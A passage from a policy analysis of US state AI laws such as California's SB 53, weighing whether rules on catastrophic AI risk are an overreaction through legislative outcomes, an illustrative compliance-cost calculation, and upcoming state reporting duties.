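| SB 243 on companion chatbots | Partly | No | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Partly | Not passed | Not passed | Disputed | Not passed | Not passed |
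| Ten-year moratorium (rejected) | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

The laws on catastrophic risk show few marks of panic, largely because they mostly require companies to disclose and report. Critics quote the most extreme bills, which reflect what alarmed people propose, but governors and opposing lobbyists have so far kept most of these proposals out of law. A sceptic can fairly answer that the lobbying was necessary because SB 1047 would otherwise be law.

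### Evidence that would show overreaction

A law can pass slowly, after long hearings, and still do more harm than good. Dickinson gives a measurable example of harm from a Mississippi law that requires social media companies to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state. There would be comparable evidence against the new AI laws if companies withheld models from California or New York but released them elsewhere, or if a cluster of developers kept their models just below 10²⁶ operations when they would otherwise have built larger ones.

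Compliance costs would be the most direct evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten large developers each spend $2 million a year on SB 53, or $20 million in total. An incident that does $1 billion in damage is at the bottom of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The law would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such an incident by

$20 million ÷ $1 billion = 2 percentage points.

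If the true cost were $200 million a year, the law would have to cut the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points to be worth the money, which is hard to believe when it mainly requires documents. Preventing a larger disaster would justify a higher cost. These calculations leave out the value of what governments learn from the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) considers informing governments the law's main purpose.

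California has to publish some of the evidence itself. From January 2027, its emergency office must report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and its technology department must advise on whether the law covers the right developers. The first count may look reassuringly low because companies don't have to report incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.
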